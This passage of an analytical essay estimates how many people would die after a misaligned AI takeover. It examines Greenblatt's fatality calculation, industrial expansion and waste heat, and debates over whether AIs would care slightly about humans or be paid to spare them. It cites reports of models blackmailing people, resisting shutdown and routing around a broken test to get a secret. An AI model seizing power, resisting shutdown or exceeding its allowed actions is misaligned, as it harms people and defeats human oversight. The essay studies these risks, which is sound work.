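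Brennan-Marquez also defines catastrophe narrowly. He thinks AIs might effectively farm humans, and that this could be good for us, as domestication arguably was for Bengal cats. People might live comfortably this way, but if it lasted, they would still be permanently disempowered.

### Leaving room for outcomes nobody listed

Each of these comparisons suggests a few possible outcomes, and the real one may not be among them. Seven Samotsvety forecasters faced this problem when they estimated how likely different kinds of catastrophe were to kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. They gave 23% to war, 22% to natural pandemics and 10% to AI. They also included a category for anything missing from the list, which four forecasters put at 15%, 20%, 20% and 30%. The pooled estimate for that category was 21%, the third highest of any category.

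One of them found this worrying because ordinary probabilistic reasoning breaks down when the right possibility isn't among the options. Another suggested calculating the allowance as a base rate, by checking how many past catastrophes would have come as a surprise. The 21% seems to be based on judgement instead.

The 21% is the chance of an unlisted disaster within a decade, so copying it directly into a forecast about life after a takeover would be a mistake. Its share of the sum of all the probabilities on the list is more comparable. That share is about a quarter after leaving out world war and American civil war, which the war category already covers, though some overlap remains.

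Suppose a forecaster assigns 50% to nearly everyone dying after a takeover, 30% to comfortable disempowerment, 15% to confinement and 5% to something worse than death. If she then reserves 25% for outcomes she hasn't thought of and shrinks the others in proportion, they become 37.5%, 22.5%, 11.25% and 3.75%. Her estimate for mass death falls by 12.5 percentage points only because she moved that probability to the unlisted outcomes. Some of those would also kill nearly everyone, so she shouldn't count the whole 25% as survival.

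## Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, listed the ways a takeover could kill people and guessed how likely each one was, whereas comparisons with other species and with coups start from past cases. He used these guesses to estimate the figures that Shlegeris borrows, 50% for expected fatalities and 25% for extinction. Greenblatt showed most of his working, so readers can check which guesses affect the results.

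Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. When the forum where he posted them featured them prominently, he said it was unfortunate that there wasn't a better post to promote. He had started writing to explain why he expected many more deaths than somebody else did, but he also finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. The version published by his employer, Redwood Research, is titled *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and subtitled "Large fractions of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely", where "unlikely" means a one-in-four chance.

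### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt's definition of a takeover is close to the one used here but narrower. The AIs must be acting egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans can control them, so an AI that obeys a malicious user doesn't count. He also excludes AIs that gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals, and futures in which digital people, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of power.

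Leaving out honest deals probably raises Greenblatt's estimate. AIs that gained power through such deals and kept their promises would probably treat people better than AIs that seized power, so someone who counts both as takeovers should expect a smaller share of people to die than Greenblatt does.

Greenblatt uses an unusually broad definition of death, which includes changing a person without their informed consent if they would consider the change as bad as death or if it makes them an extremely different person. Under this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brains to approve of it would have killed everyone. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a computer program, counts as death if the person didn't agree to it and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection. Uploading with consent doesn't count unless the AI stores the copy and never runs it. In a comment, Greenblatt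 said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much.

Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He doesn't count cases where people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He also ignores any unconnected humans that an AI might simulate later. If fifty people survived in a reserve, he wouldn't call that extinction, but a question with a threshold of 5,000 people would count it as extinction. His 25% is therefore a little low as an answer to such a question.

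The estimate gives almost no information about how survivors would live. Greenblatt notes that people could also suffer fates that are as bad as death or worse but don't count as death even under his definition. He gives no probability for these fates.

### Killing to win, and killing on purpose

An AI might kill people to improve its chance of taking over. It might also kill them afterwards if it has only partial control and people still pose a slight threat. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because a weak AI would find it harder to be confident of winning without killing anyone. Failed attempts before the successful one could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass death.

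An AI may need human allies for a while, and the comparison with coups moderately persuaded Greenblatt to expect fewer deaths. One commenter expected more deaths, thinking a nuclear war might suit an AI. Greenblatt replied that even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. On average, he expects it to kill 25% of people, and he puts the chance of extinction at 5%. Both estimates assume that industry doesn't wipe out humanity later.

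Some AIs might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with peculiar preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks these preferences are unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, which he thinks would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He estimates an 8% chance that an AI kills many people out of hostile motives and a 4% chance that it kills everyone.

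### How industry could kill everyone

Greenblatt expects more deaths from industrial expansion than from either of these causes. The AIs, or their successors, would build power plants, factories and robots, and use them to build more. They might heat the planet until the oceans boiled, take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, or eventually dismantle the Earth. This could happen even if they didn't dislike people. He thinks everybody would die if the AIs had all the power and no reason to keep humans alive.

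Whether this could happen within a human lifetime depends on how fast industry could grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast physical output could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything. He found that output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods, or closer to every two years without burning fossil fuels. Today's economy can't grow that fast because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

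The first doublings would take longer, because the world has few robots and few machines for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open.

Nearly all the energy that industry gets from fuel or nuclear reactions ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the resulting warming with a simple formula:

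ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the average surface temperature without the waste heat, about 288 kelvin, and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share of sunlight reflected back to space, about 0.3.

Q is only about 0.04 watts per square metre today. Warming of ten degrees would require about 35 watts per square metre, nearly 900 times as much, or just under ten doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, that warming would take about ten years at Binder's faster rate and twenty at the slower one, plus a few years for the slow start. Between thirteen and fourteen doublings would raise the average surface temperature to 100 degrees Celsius. If energy use grew by 1% a year, ten degrees of warming would take nearly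 700 years, which is consistent with Balbi and Lingam's finding that such growth would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

These dates are rough. The formula leaves out most of the climate system, including the extra water vapour that would trap more heat. Solar panels would add less heat than reactors, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The AIs could also move their industry into space. But Binder assumes no new technology. AIs capable of taking over would probably invent some, so growth might be faster than he calculates.

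Someone who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That criticism is fair if people remain in charge, since they could regulate the machines or spend the output on themselves. After a takeover, human regulation would no longer be an obstacle, so any restraint would have to come from the AIs. Greenblatt allows that some might choose it, perhaps because they dislike change. If only one of several AIs wanted to expand quickly, it would do so unless the others made an agreement with it or fought it.

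### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt thinks people have a good chance of surviving the expansion because saving them would be extremely cheap for the AIs. He gives rough costs for three ways of doing it:

| What the AIs preserve | Delay to their expansion | Share of their eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Probably under a year | Probably under a billionth |
| People's bodies, perhaps in shelters | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | Probably well under a billionth |
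| People as uploads only | However long the scanning takes | Perhaps a trillionth |

The main loss to the AIs is time. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, and AIs that set out later can settle fewer of them. This happens over billions of years, so a one-month delay would lose them very little. The shelters themselves matter far less than the delay. Greenblatt thinks that even giving humans a whole star for the long term would be a much smaller loss than the delay, at least for a patient AI that doesn't prefer nearby resources.

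When a commenter suspected that the delay would be longer, Greenblatt replied that an AI could keep it short by expanding at full speed until it could build enough shelters, pausing to move people into them, and then continuing. He thought this would probably take less than a month if AI progress had been fast. Leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the building in space would take longer, but probably less than a year and at most about three.

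The figure for uploads is the least certain of the three. A trillionth is a thousand times smaller than a billionth, but Greenblatt later said the delay from scanning everyone seemed comparable to the delay from moving everyone into shelters. If so, uploading would save the AIs very little, so they would have less reason to choose it over keeping people physically alive.

An AI willing to use only a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive might boil the oceans and confine the survivors to a shelter. Such a weak motive would also do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that needs to kill people to win stands to lose far more than a billionth of its resources by sparing them, and Greenblatt thinks only a strong desire to keep people alive would greatly reduce those deaths.

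### When a small motive isn't enough

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI might have a small motive to keep people alive and let industry kill them anyway.

An impatient AI might be unwilling to wait if a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of everything it values. A person who discounts the future by 3% a year loses about 0.25% by waiting a month, which is roughly 2,500 times that threshold. An AI with this ordinary degree of impatience would need to care about people quite a lot to pause for them.

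Greenblatt replies that a takeover is evidence against impatience, because impatient AIs have less to gain from taking over and are more willing to accept deals from humans. This argument works well for extreme impatience, since a takeover that lasts a year is worthless to an AI that cares almost entirely about the next week. But an AI that discounts by 3% a year would lose very little over that year, so its impatience would hardly deter it from seizing power and could still stop it from waiting for the shelters. Greenblatt may have given this case too little weight.

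Several AIs might also be racing to expand, with no way to coordinate. If one paused to protect people, its rivals could take a substantial part of the resources it would otherwise have won. It would then lose far more than a billionth of those resources, even though the AIs as a group could have saved everyone while giving up almost none.

The last possibility is neglect. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their other work. For example, a billionth of the world's yearly economic output is about $110,000, and humanity leaves plenty of worthwhile things undone that would cost no more than that. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial programme might be better at pursuing such priorities, but they could still make mistakes or never get round to it.

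John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, considers irrational behaviour a more serious problem. He thinks AI systems that defy people today have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. If the AIs that take over are like this, they may not consider the resources needed for shelters at all. An AI has to be competent to defeat humanity, so wildly erratic AIs are less likely to win, but an AI that plans well could still have deranged goals.

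Greenblatt puts the combined chance of all these failures at about 20%, without dividing it among them.

### The calculation

This table separates Greenblatt's guesses from the figures calculated from them. He didn't write out every calculation, so some are reconstructed. All the figures assume that a takeover has happened.

| Step | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% | Judgement |
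| A small motive isn't enough | 20% | Judgement |
| The motive exists and is enough | about 70% | Calculated: 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% |
| The AI has a much stronger motive | 30% | Judgement |
| Failure rate after allowing for stronger motives | 15% | Judgement |
| Expansion kills a large share of people | 25% | Partly calculated: 1 − 0.85 × 0.85 = 28%, which he then lowers |
| Expansion kills everyone | 15% | Judgement |
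| Hostile motives kill everyone | 4% | Judgement |
| The takeover itself kills everyone | 5% | Judgement |
| Extinction from any cause | about 25% | Calculated: 15% + 4% + 5% = 24% |
| Share of people who die if humanity survives | 35% | Judgement |
| Expected fatalities | about 50% | Calculated: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 51% |

The 85% covers both AIs that care about people and AIs that keep people alive in exchange for something from someone else. There is a large, separate dispute about whether either kind of AI is likely.

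A stronger motive is one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Such a motive would probably outweigh impatience or competition. If 30% of the AIs with any motive had one this strong, and it always worked, the failure rate would fall from 20% to 14% (0.20 × 0.70), so 15% is about right. The last reduction, from 28% to 25%, accounts for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

Greenblatt doesn't explain his estimate that expansion would kill everyone in 15% of takeovers. It equals the chance that the AI has no motive to keep people alive (100% − 85%), and he believes expansion would kill everyone in that case. If the 15% comes from there, the remaining ten percentage points are takeovers in which the AI has a motive but it isn't enough, so many people die and some survive. That division seems reasonable, although a race between AIs might also leave no survivors.

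His total for extinction involves adding three probabilities, which is correct only if they never overlap. Sometimes they would. An AI might hate people and also run industry that would have killed them anyway. If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

compared with 24% from adding. The overlap could be larger still. If every AI that hated people enough to exterminate them also belonged to the 15% whose industry would kill everyone, hostile motives would add nothing, and the total would be about 19%. None of this matters much next to the uncertainty in the inputs, and Greenblatt was rounding to the nearest five points anyway.

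He also gives the 35% without working, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. He expects expansion to kill about 30% of people on average, of which about 14 percentage points come from takeovers in which it leaves survivors. Spread over the 85% of takeovers in which expansion doesn't cause extinction, this is about 16% of people. The takeover itself would kill about 21% when it doesn't kill everyone. Hostile motives add perhaps 3%, supposing that they kill 70% of people in the cases where they kill many but not all. The share who die from at least one of these is then

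1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97) ≈ 36%

### Which guesses matter most

The next table varies two inputs: the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and the share of people who die in the takeover itself. The calculation treats the causes as independent, so it starts from a 22% chance of extinction instead of 25%. It also assumes that expansion kills everyone if the AI has no motive to keep them alive.

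| Input changed | Extinction | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of at least a small motive is 95% instead of 85% | 13% | 45% |
| Chance of at least a small motive is 50% | 54% | 71% |
| Chance of at least a small motive is 15% | 86% | 91% |
| The takeover kills 10% of people on average instead of 25% | 22% | 41% |
| The takeover kills 50% of people on average | 22% | 67% |

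The chance of extinction depends overwhelmingly on the AI's motive. The row with 15% matches the view of a reader who replied on the Redwood Research site. After considering both training and trade, this reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions, and could have accepted every other number in his calculation and still concluded that a takeover would probably kill everyone.

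The size of this effect depends on the assumption about AIs with no motive. If expansion instead left no survivors in 60% of the cases in which it kills a large share of people (the ratio of Greenblatt's 15% to his 25%), lowering the chance of a motive to 50% would raise the chance of extinction to 37%, not 54%. The assumption in the table fits his reasoning better, since he sees nothing besides a motive that would stop industry from killing the last survivors.

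Expected fatalities depend on both the AIs' motives and how deadly the takeover is. Someone could agree with Greenblatt about motives and still expect two thirds of humanity to die, if they expected the takeover to kill half of humanity on average. Such a takeover would also be more likely to kill everyone, so the risk of extinction would probably rise a little. If the chance of the takeover itself killing everyone doubled from 5% to 10%, the total risk of extinction would be 27%. Hostile motives matter much less. Doubling both of his figures for them gives a 26% risk of extinction and expected fatalities of 54%.

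Greenblatt later became less optimistic about expansion. In the comments, he raised the chance that it kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%, and the chance of what is effectively extinction from 15% to about 25%. Part of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. With 25% in place of 15%, the same calculation gives about 32% for extinction and 56% for expected fatalities. The well-known figures of 25% and 50% are therefore probably a few points below what he later believed.

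### Would a takeover stop halfway?

Levin thinks a takeover that kills about half of humanity is very unlikely, even if the average death toll across possible takeovers is 50%. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%.

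His argument about resistance is plausible for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity, but weaker for one that already has effectively all power, because that AI might be able to move people into shelters even if they resisted. The forecasts also conflict less than they appear to, because Greenblatt's 35% for takeovers with survivors is an average. It would be correct if about a third of those takeovers killed nearly everyone and the rest killed almost nobody.

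Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he gets expected fatalities of about 89% given a takeover. He doesn't show the calculation, but this one gives the same answer if half of humanity dies in the middle group:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89%

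If he did this, he counted every future with many deaths as a takeover and every future with few deaths as something else. The 89% would then depend on the assumption that a nearly bloodless takeover can't happen, which is one of the main points in dispute. If ten of the 63 percentage points are takeovers in which almost nobody dies, expected fatalities fall to 33/47, or 70%. If thirty points are, expected fatalities fall to 49%, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure.

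### Why Greenblatt thinks the total changes little

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, it probably shouldn't make much difference to what people do whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, or whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely. He reasons that humans would be disempowered either way, and that AIs would probably put the rest of the universe to much worse use than people would have. Levin agrees.

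The argument is strongest for people who care mainly about the very long run. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the gap between 25% and 90% is large. If the chance of takeover within ten years is 35%, as Shlegeris estimates, the expected loss is 9% of humanity at the lower figure and 32% at the higher one. That difference could change how many years such a person would be willing to delay a technology that might also cure their diseases.

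Greenblatt mentions that some interventions could reduce deaths from earlier, failed takeover attempts even if AIs eventually took over. The value of these interventions also depends on the total. Most of the people they saved would survive the final takeover if it killed 25% of people, but if it killed 90%, most would gain only the years between the failed attempt and the takeover.

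## Would an AI that cares slightly about humans keep them alive?

Greenblatt guesses that in 85% of takeovers, the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. His estimate of the chance of extinction depends mostly on this guess, which he ran out of time to argue for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such a motive is very unlikely and probably wouldn't save anyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the two wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for the claim in its title. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said yes, but only for AI built with anything like modern methods and today's poor understanding of AI.

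The central claims of *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Most of the dispute is over whether AI would care a little, and what effect that would have.

### An AI that doesn't care at all

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is truly indifferent to people and all other sentient life. Such an AI would still want energy, and living things contain a lot of it. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use this energy to launch its probes a little sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. The Sun would supply far more energy,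 but if the AI surrounded it with collectors, Earth would freeze and people would die as a side effect. An indifferent AI could use both sources.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them looks easier than watching them all forever. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That seems right for an AI that already has complete control, so the risk of people building a rival matters mainly before the AI gains that control.

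Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect an AI to leave Earth alone. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would give up that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he doesn't give people $77 just because he can easily afford it. The Sun's size also matters little if the AI does care about people. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive with a far smaller star.

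This argument depends on an AI that always wants more. Yudkowsky expects companies to build one, because an AI that gives up easily is less profitable. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In one security test, the program that o1 had to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a way to start a new copy, and made that copy print the secret o1 was supposed to steal. Persisting at an assigned task is very different from wanting all the Sun's light, though one ambitious AI among many could be enough for the argument to apply.

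Paul Christiano objected that killing people would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh the gain. He thought pure indifference was a less likely cause of mass death than war between AIs, killing by AIs too weak to win otherwise, or preferences such as impatience and dislike of humans. Soares accepted that his essay alone doesn't show that everyone would die, because it doesn't argue that an AI would be indifferent.

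### Where slight caring could come from

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too. It would learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and being kind to humans would be useful during training.

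In the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano summarises Yudkowsky as arguing that human kindness came from about ten accidents of human history, and that an AI would have a different history. For example, people needed to trade favours, lived among allies, and understood others through empathy. Christiano thinks such a long list makes kindness in an AI more likely, because each item seems to encourage kindness by itself, and other minds would have their own influences of this kind.

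Suppose another kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of having each of ten such features. Its chance of being kind would be about 0.1% if kindness required all ten, and 99.9% if any one were enough. The truth could be anywhere in between, and some of the features may have no counterpart in a machine, but a long list of causes doesn't by itself make kindness improbable.

Christiano worries about one difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and those motives had little time to change once people became more intelligent. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so if kindness often reduced its reward, training would eventually remove it. He could see this lowering the chance that an AI cares slightly about humans to 50% or somewhat lower, but not to 10%.

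The reader on the Redwood Research site who doubted Greenblatt's 85% gave only about a 1% chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it got from training. This reader thought that making an AI care about people in a way that survives superintelligence would require so much to go right that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. The argument is good if slight caring takes the same skill as full alignment. But if slight caring is a by-product of learning from humans, as Greenblatt suspects, the argument is much weaker, because an AI could care slightly even if its developers had otherwise failed to align it.

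### A share of the universe or a fixed price

Greenblatt defines slight caring as being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. A commenter on his post thought an AI would more naturally assign humanity a fixed value rather than a fraction of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't fill 1% of the pantry with apples, but just eats peaches. A billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, which the AI might prefer to use for something else.

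The reader who doubted the 85% also supplied some numbers in a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In this reader's example, the AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Keeping eight billion people alive is therefore worth 8 billion units. Suppose that sparing them always costs the AI a billionth of the stars it could reach, because it has to delay its expansion. If it could reach N stars, the two rules are:

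Fixed price: spare people if 8 billion > 1,000 × N / 1 billion

Fixed share: spare people if the share the AI will give up > 1 / 1 billion

N appears only in the fixed-price rule. For the other rule, suppose the AI will give up at most two billionths of whatever it could have.

| What the AI could reach | Cost of sparing people | Fixed price | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 galaxy | 100 stars, or 100,000 units | People live | People live |
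| 80,000 galaxies | 8 million stars, or 8 billion units | Exactly break-even | People live |
| 1 billion galaxies | 100 billion stars, or 100 trillion units | People die | People live |

In the last row, sparing people would take 12,500 times as much as the fixed-price AI is willing to give up, even though it values them as much as it did in the first row.

The more galaxies this AI could reach, the more it would lose by delaying its expansion, but giving people their own star forever would always take 1,000 units, which it would gladly give up. If it could expand at full speed without harming anyone, perhaps by building its first probes from asteroids, people would survive under either rule. So for an AI that will give up only a fixed amount for humans, it matters enormously whether the delay is a month, an hour or nothing at all.

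If an AI's satisfaction rises in proportion to the number of stars it uses, it would give up at most a fixed number of stars to keep humans alive. If its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of that number, so that every doubling adds the same amount, it would give up at most a fixed share of its stars. Losing a billionth of them would then reduce its satisfaction by the same amount whether it had one galaxy or a billion.

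Greenblatt says he isn't assuming diminishing returns of this kind. He thinks an AI might care about how it treats those who already exist, as well as about how the universe ends up. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But someone who would do it for a fixed amount larger than one galaxy would also refuse, so the example doesn't show that people follow the fixed-share rule. Asking them about a million galaxies would be a better test.

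It is hard to see why sharing people's insensitivity to scale would badly damage a superintelligence's general capabilities. The commenter thought it would, and so found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share it. But Soares himself refers readers to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that includes goals with diminishing returns.

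Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight contains a better argument that resources would not become less valuable to an AI as it gained more of them. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, he expects that more energy would always further at least one of them a little. Even if every other goal had diminishing returns, that one would dominate the AI's choices once it had enough galaxies. The AI could avoid this if each goal had its own share of the resources, but it is unclear whether training would produce that structure.

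Greenblatt wouldn't count an AI as having the small motive if it would give up only a fixed amount for humans and that amount was too small to keep them alive. Someone who thinks half of the AIs he counts as slightly caring are like this should therefore lower his 85% estimate to 42.5%. This raises the chance of extinction in the earlier calculation from 22% to 61%.

### What would the AI keep alive?

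Soares also doubts that a weak preference about humans would protect the people who exist now. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky compare such an AI to conservationists. People want to preserve nature, but with enough power they would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity could similarly alter humans to suit its other preferences. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he would say that an AI had killed people if it replaced them with an improved imitation.

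Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart to prevent this, and let most of them ruin their minds with careless wishes. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions because they doubt an AI would develop the preference at all.

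Christiano replied that when people try to help a creature and find that it hates the proposed help, they normally try something else. An AI could notice that humans don't want to die without having a complete theory of what is good for them. This is a strong reply to the claim that people would die. Several of the illustrations also leave people alive, at least for a while. The illustrations are better evidence for permanent disempowerment, or something worse, than for extinction.

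During this exchange, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. He also said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence that people would end up dead, leaving aside any copies that aliens might buy, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. That was in 2023, before the book, so he may have become more confident since.

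Greenblatt defines death so broadly that warping everyone could count as extinction, but a forecaster who counted living bodies would record the same outcome as survival.

An AI might also lose its kindness when it thought its values through. It might see no reason to favour minds that happen to exist over better ones it could create. One commenter, who loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. An AI with this attitude to humans might let everyone live out a comfortable life but allow no more births. Humanity would then go extinct within Greenblatt's 300 years without the AI killing anyone.

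Christiano doubts that humans would abandon 99% of their kindness if they had time to reflect. Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would steer its reflection away from any result it could predict and would find horrifying. But an AI could approve of every small change to its values and still end up with values that would horrify humans, because it would judge each change by its own standards.

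An AI that cares slightly about humans could also make survivors' lives worse. If it gave a trillionth of its concern to respecting weak creatures, it might give as much to watching its enemies suffer or exercising arbitrary power. A commenter who raised this possibility said that, from a purely selfish perspective, they might prefer to be killed. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, since he was arguing only against complete indifference. A high chance that an AI has some preference about humans is therefore a reason to expect that extinction is less likely, but not necessarily that survivors would be happier.

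### Does survival require exactly the right amount of caring?

Levin, who puts expected fatalities at about 89% if an AI takes over, thinks an AI would kill billions of people and spare the rest only if it had a "Goldilocks" preference. It would have to care enough to avoid exterminating humanity, but too little to mind billions of deaths.

How narrow that range looks depends on how one measures caring. Suppose shelters would take a billionth of an AI's resources, while killing half of humanity would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. An AI willing to give up more than a billionth of its resources to save people, but less than a hundredth, would kill half of them to win and then shelter the rest. That range covers seven powers of ten. It is narrow only if AIs tend to care either a great deal or not at all, which is possible but would have to be argued separately.

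Levin also argues that human defences tend to hold for a while and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. This is a good reason to expect that intermediate death tolls are unlikely when people have to protect themselves from the AI. Like his argument about resistance, it has much less force if the AI is sheltering people.

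A commenter on Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. This implies a 33% chance of extinction after such a takeover. The commenter later judged both mass death and extinction notably less likely.

### What current models can show

Today's chatbots usually treat people well, which looks like evidence that they care at least slightly about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. In their example, developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to value smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these would get the barn painted. The developers couldn't tell from the red barn which motive the AI had, but the difference would matter a great deal if the AI later became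 much more powerful.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviews one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* In a talk on the same argument, he said he wasn't sure that current techniques would produce alien motives, because AIs learn from so much human writing that human-like concepts are at least available to shape what they want. Evolution had no comparable material, so comparing AI training to it may exaggerate how strange an AI's motives would be. But an AI can have a concept of kindness without caring about people, since it needs the same concept to imitate a kind person or to deceive one.

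Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI cares about people if an indifferent AI would have learned to behave the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model cares slightly about people. She expects a caring model to pass a kindness test 99% of the time, and an indifferent one that has learned that kindness earns reward to pass 95% of the time. If the model passes, her estimate rises only to 51%. A thousand similar tests wouldn't help much if the same learned habit produced all the results.

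Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret. In invented scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025, leading models blackmailed people, and even took actions that would have caused a death, to avoid being shut down. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that in some shutdown tests, models resisted because their instructions were unclear, and stopped resisting when the instructions were clarified.

Even a model that isn't confused might sacrifice a person for something it values highly and still care slightly about people, since almost any important goal would outweigh slight caring. The blackmail tests are therefore evidence about whether AIs would kill to gain power. A test of slight caring would let the model achieve its goal in full either way, then check whether it would spare somebody when it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

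The commenter with the peaches pointed out another problem with asking models what they would do with Earth, which is that a quick answer is a single choice, while expanding across the galaxy involves many. If a model chose to preserve Earth one time in ten, and chose again independently at each of six stages of a plan, Earth would survive one time in a million. A model with a settled commitment to people wouldn't choose afresh at every stage, so a useful test would have to follow the model through a long plan and check whether the commitment lasted.

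## Would anyone else pay an AI to keep humans alive?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if somebody else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt includes this possibility in his 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, but he doesn't say how much it contributes. For example, a 50% chance that the AI cares about people and an independent 70% chance that it expects a large enough payment would produce his figure (1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85%). Someone who accepted the first number but dismissed payment would put the chance of a motive at 50%. In the earlier calculation, lowering the chance from 85% to 50% more than doubled the chance of extinction after a takeover.

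*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces one version of the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses unfriendly AIs directly and offers them selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity.

### A small cost and a small chance of payment

Suppose keeping everyone alive would take a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually control, which is more than Greenblatt expects. The AI thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will pay it a millionth of the same total for living humans. The expected payment is

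0.01 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

The expected payment is ten times the cost, so an AI that only wanted more resources would keep people alive. It would break even at a 0.1% chance of payment.

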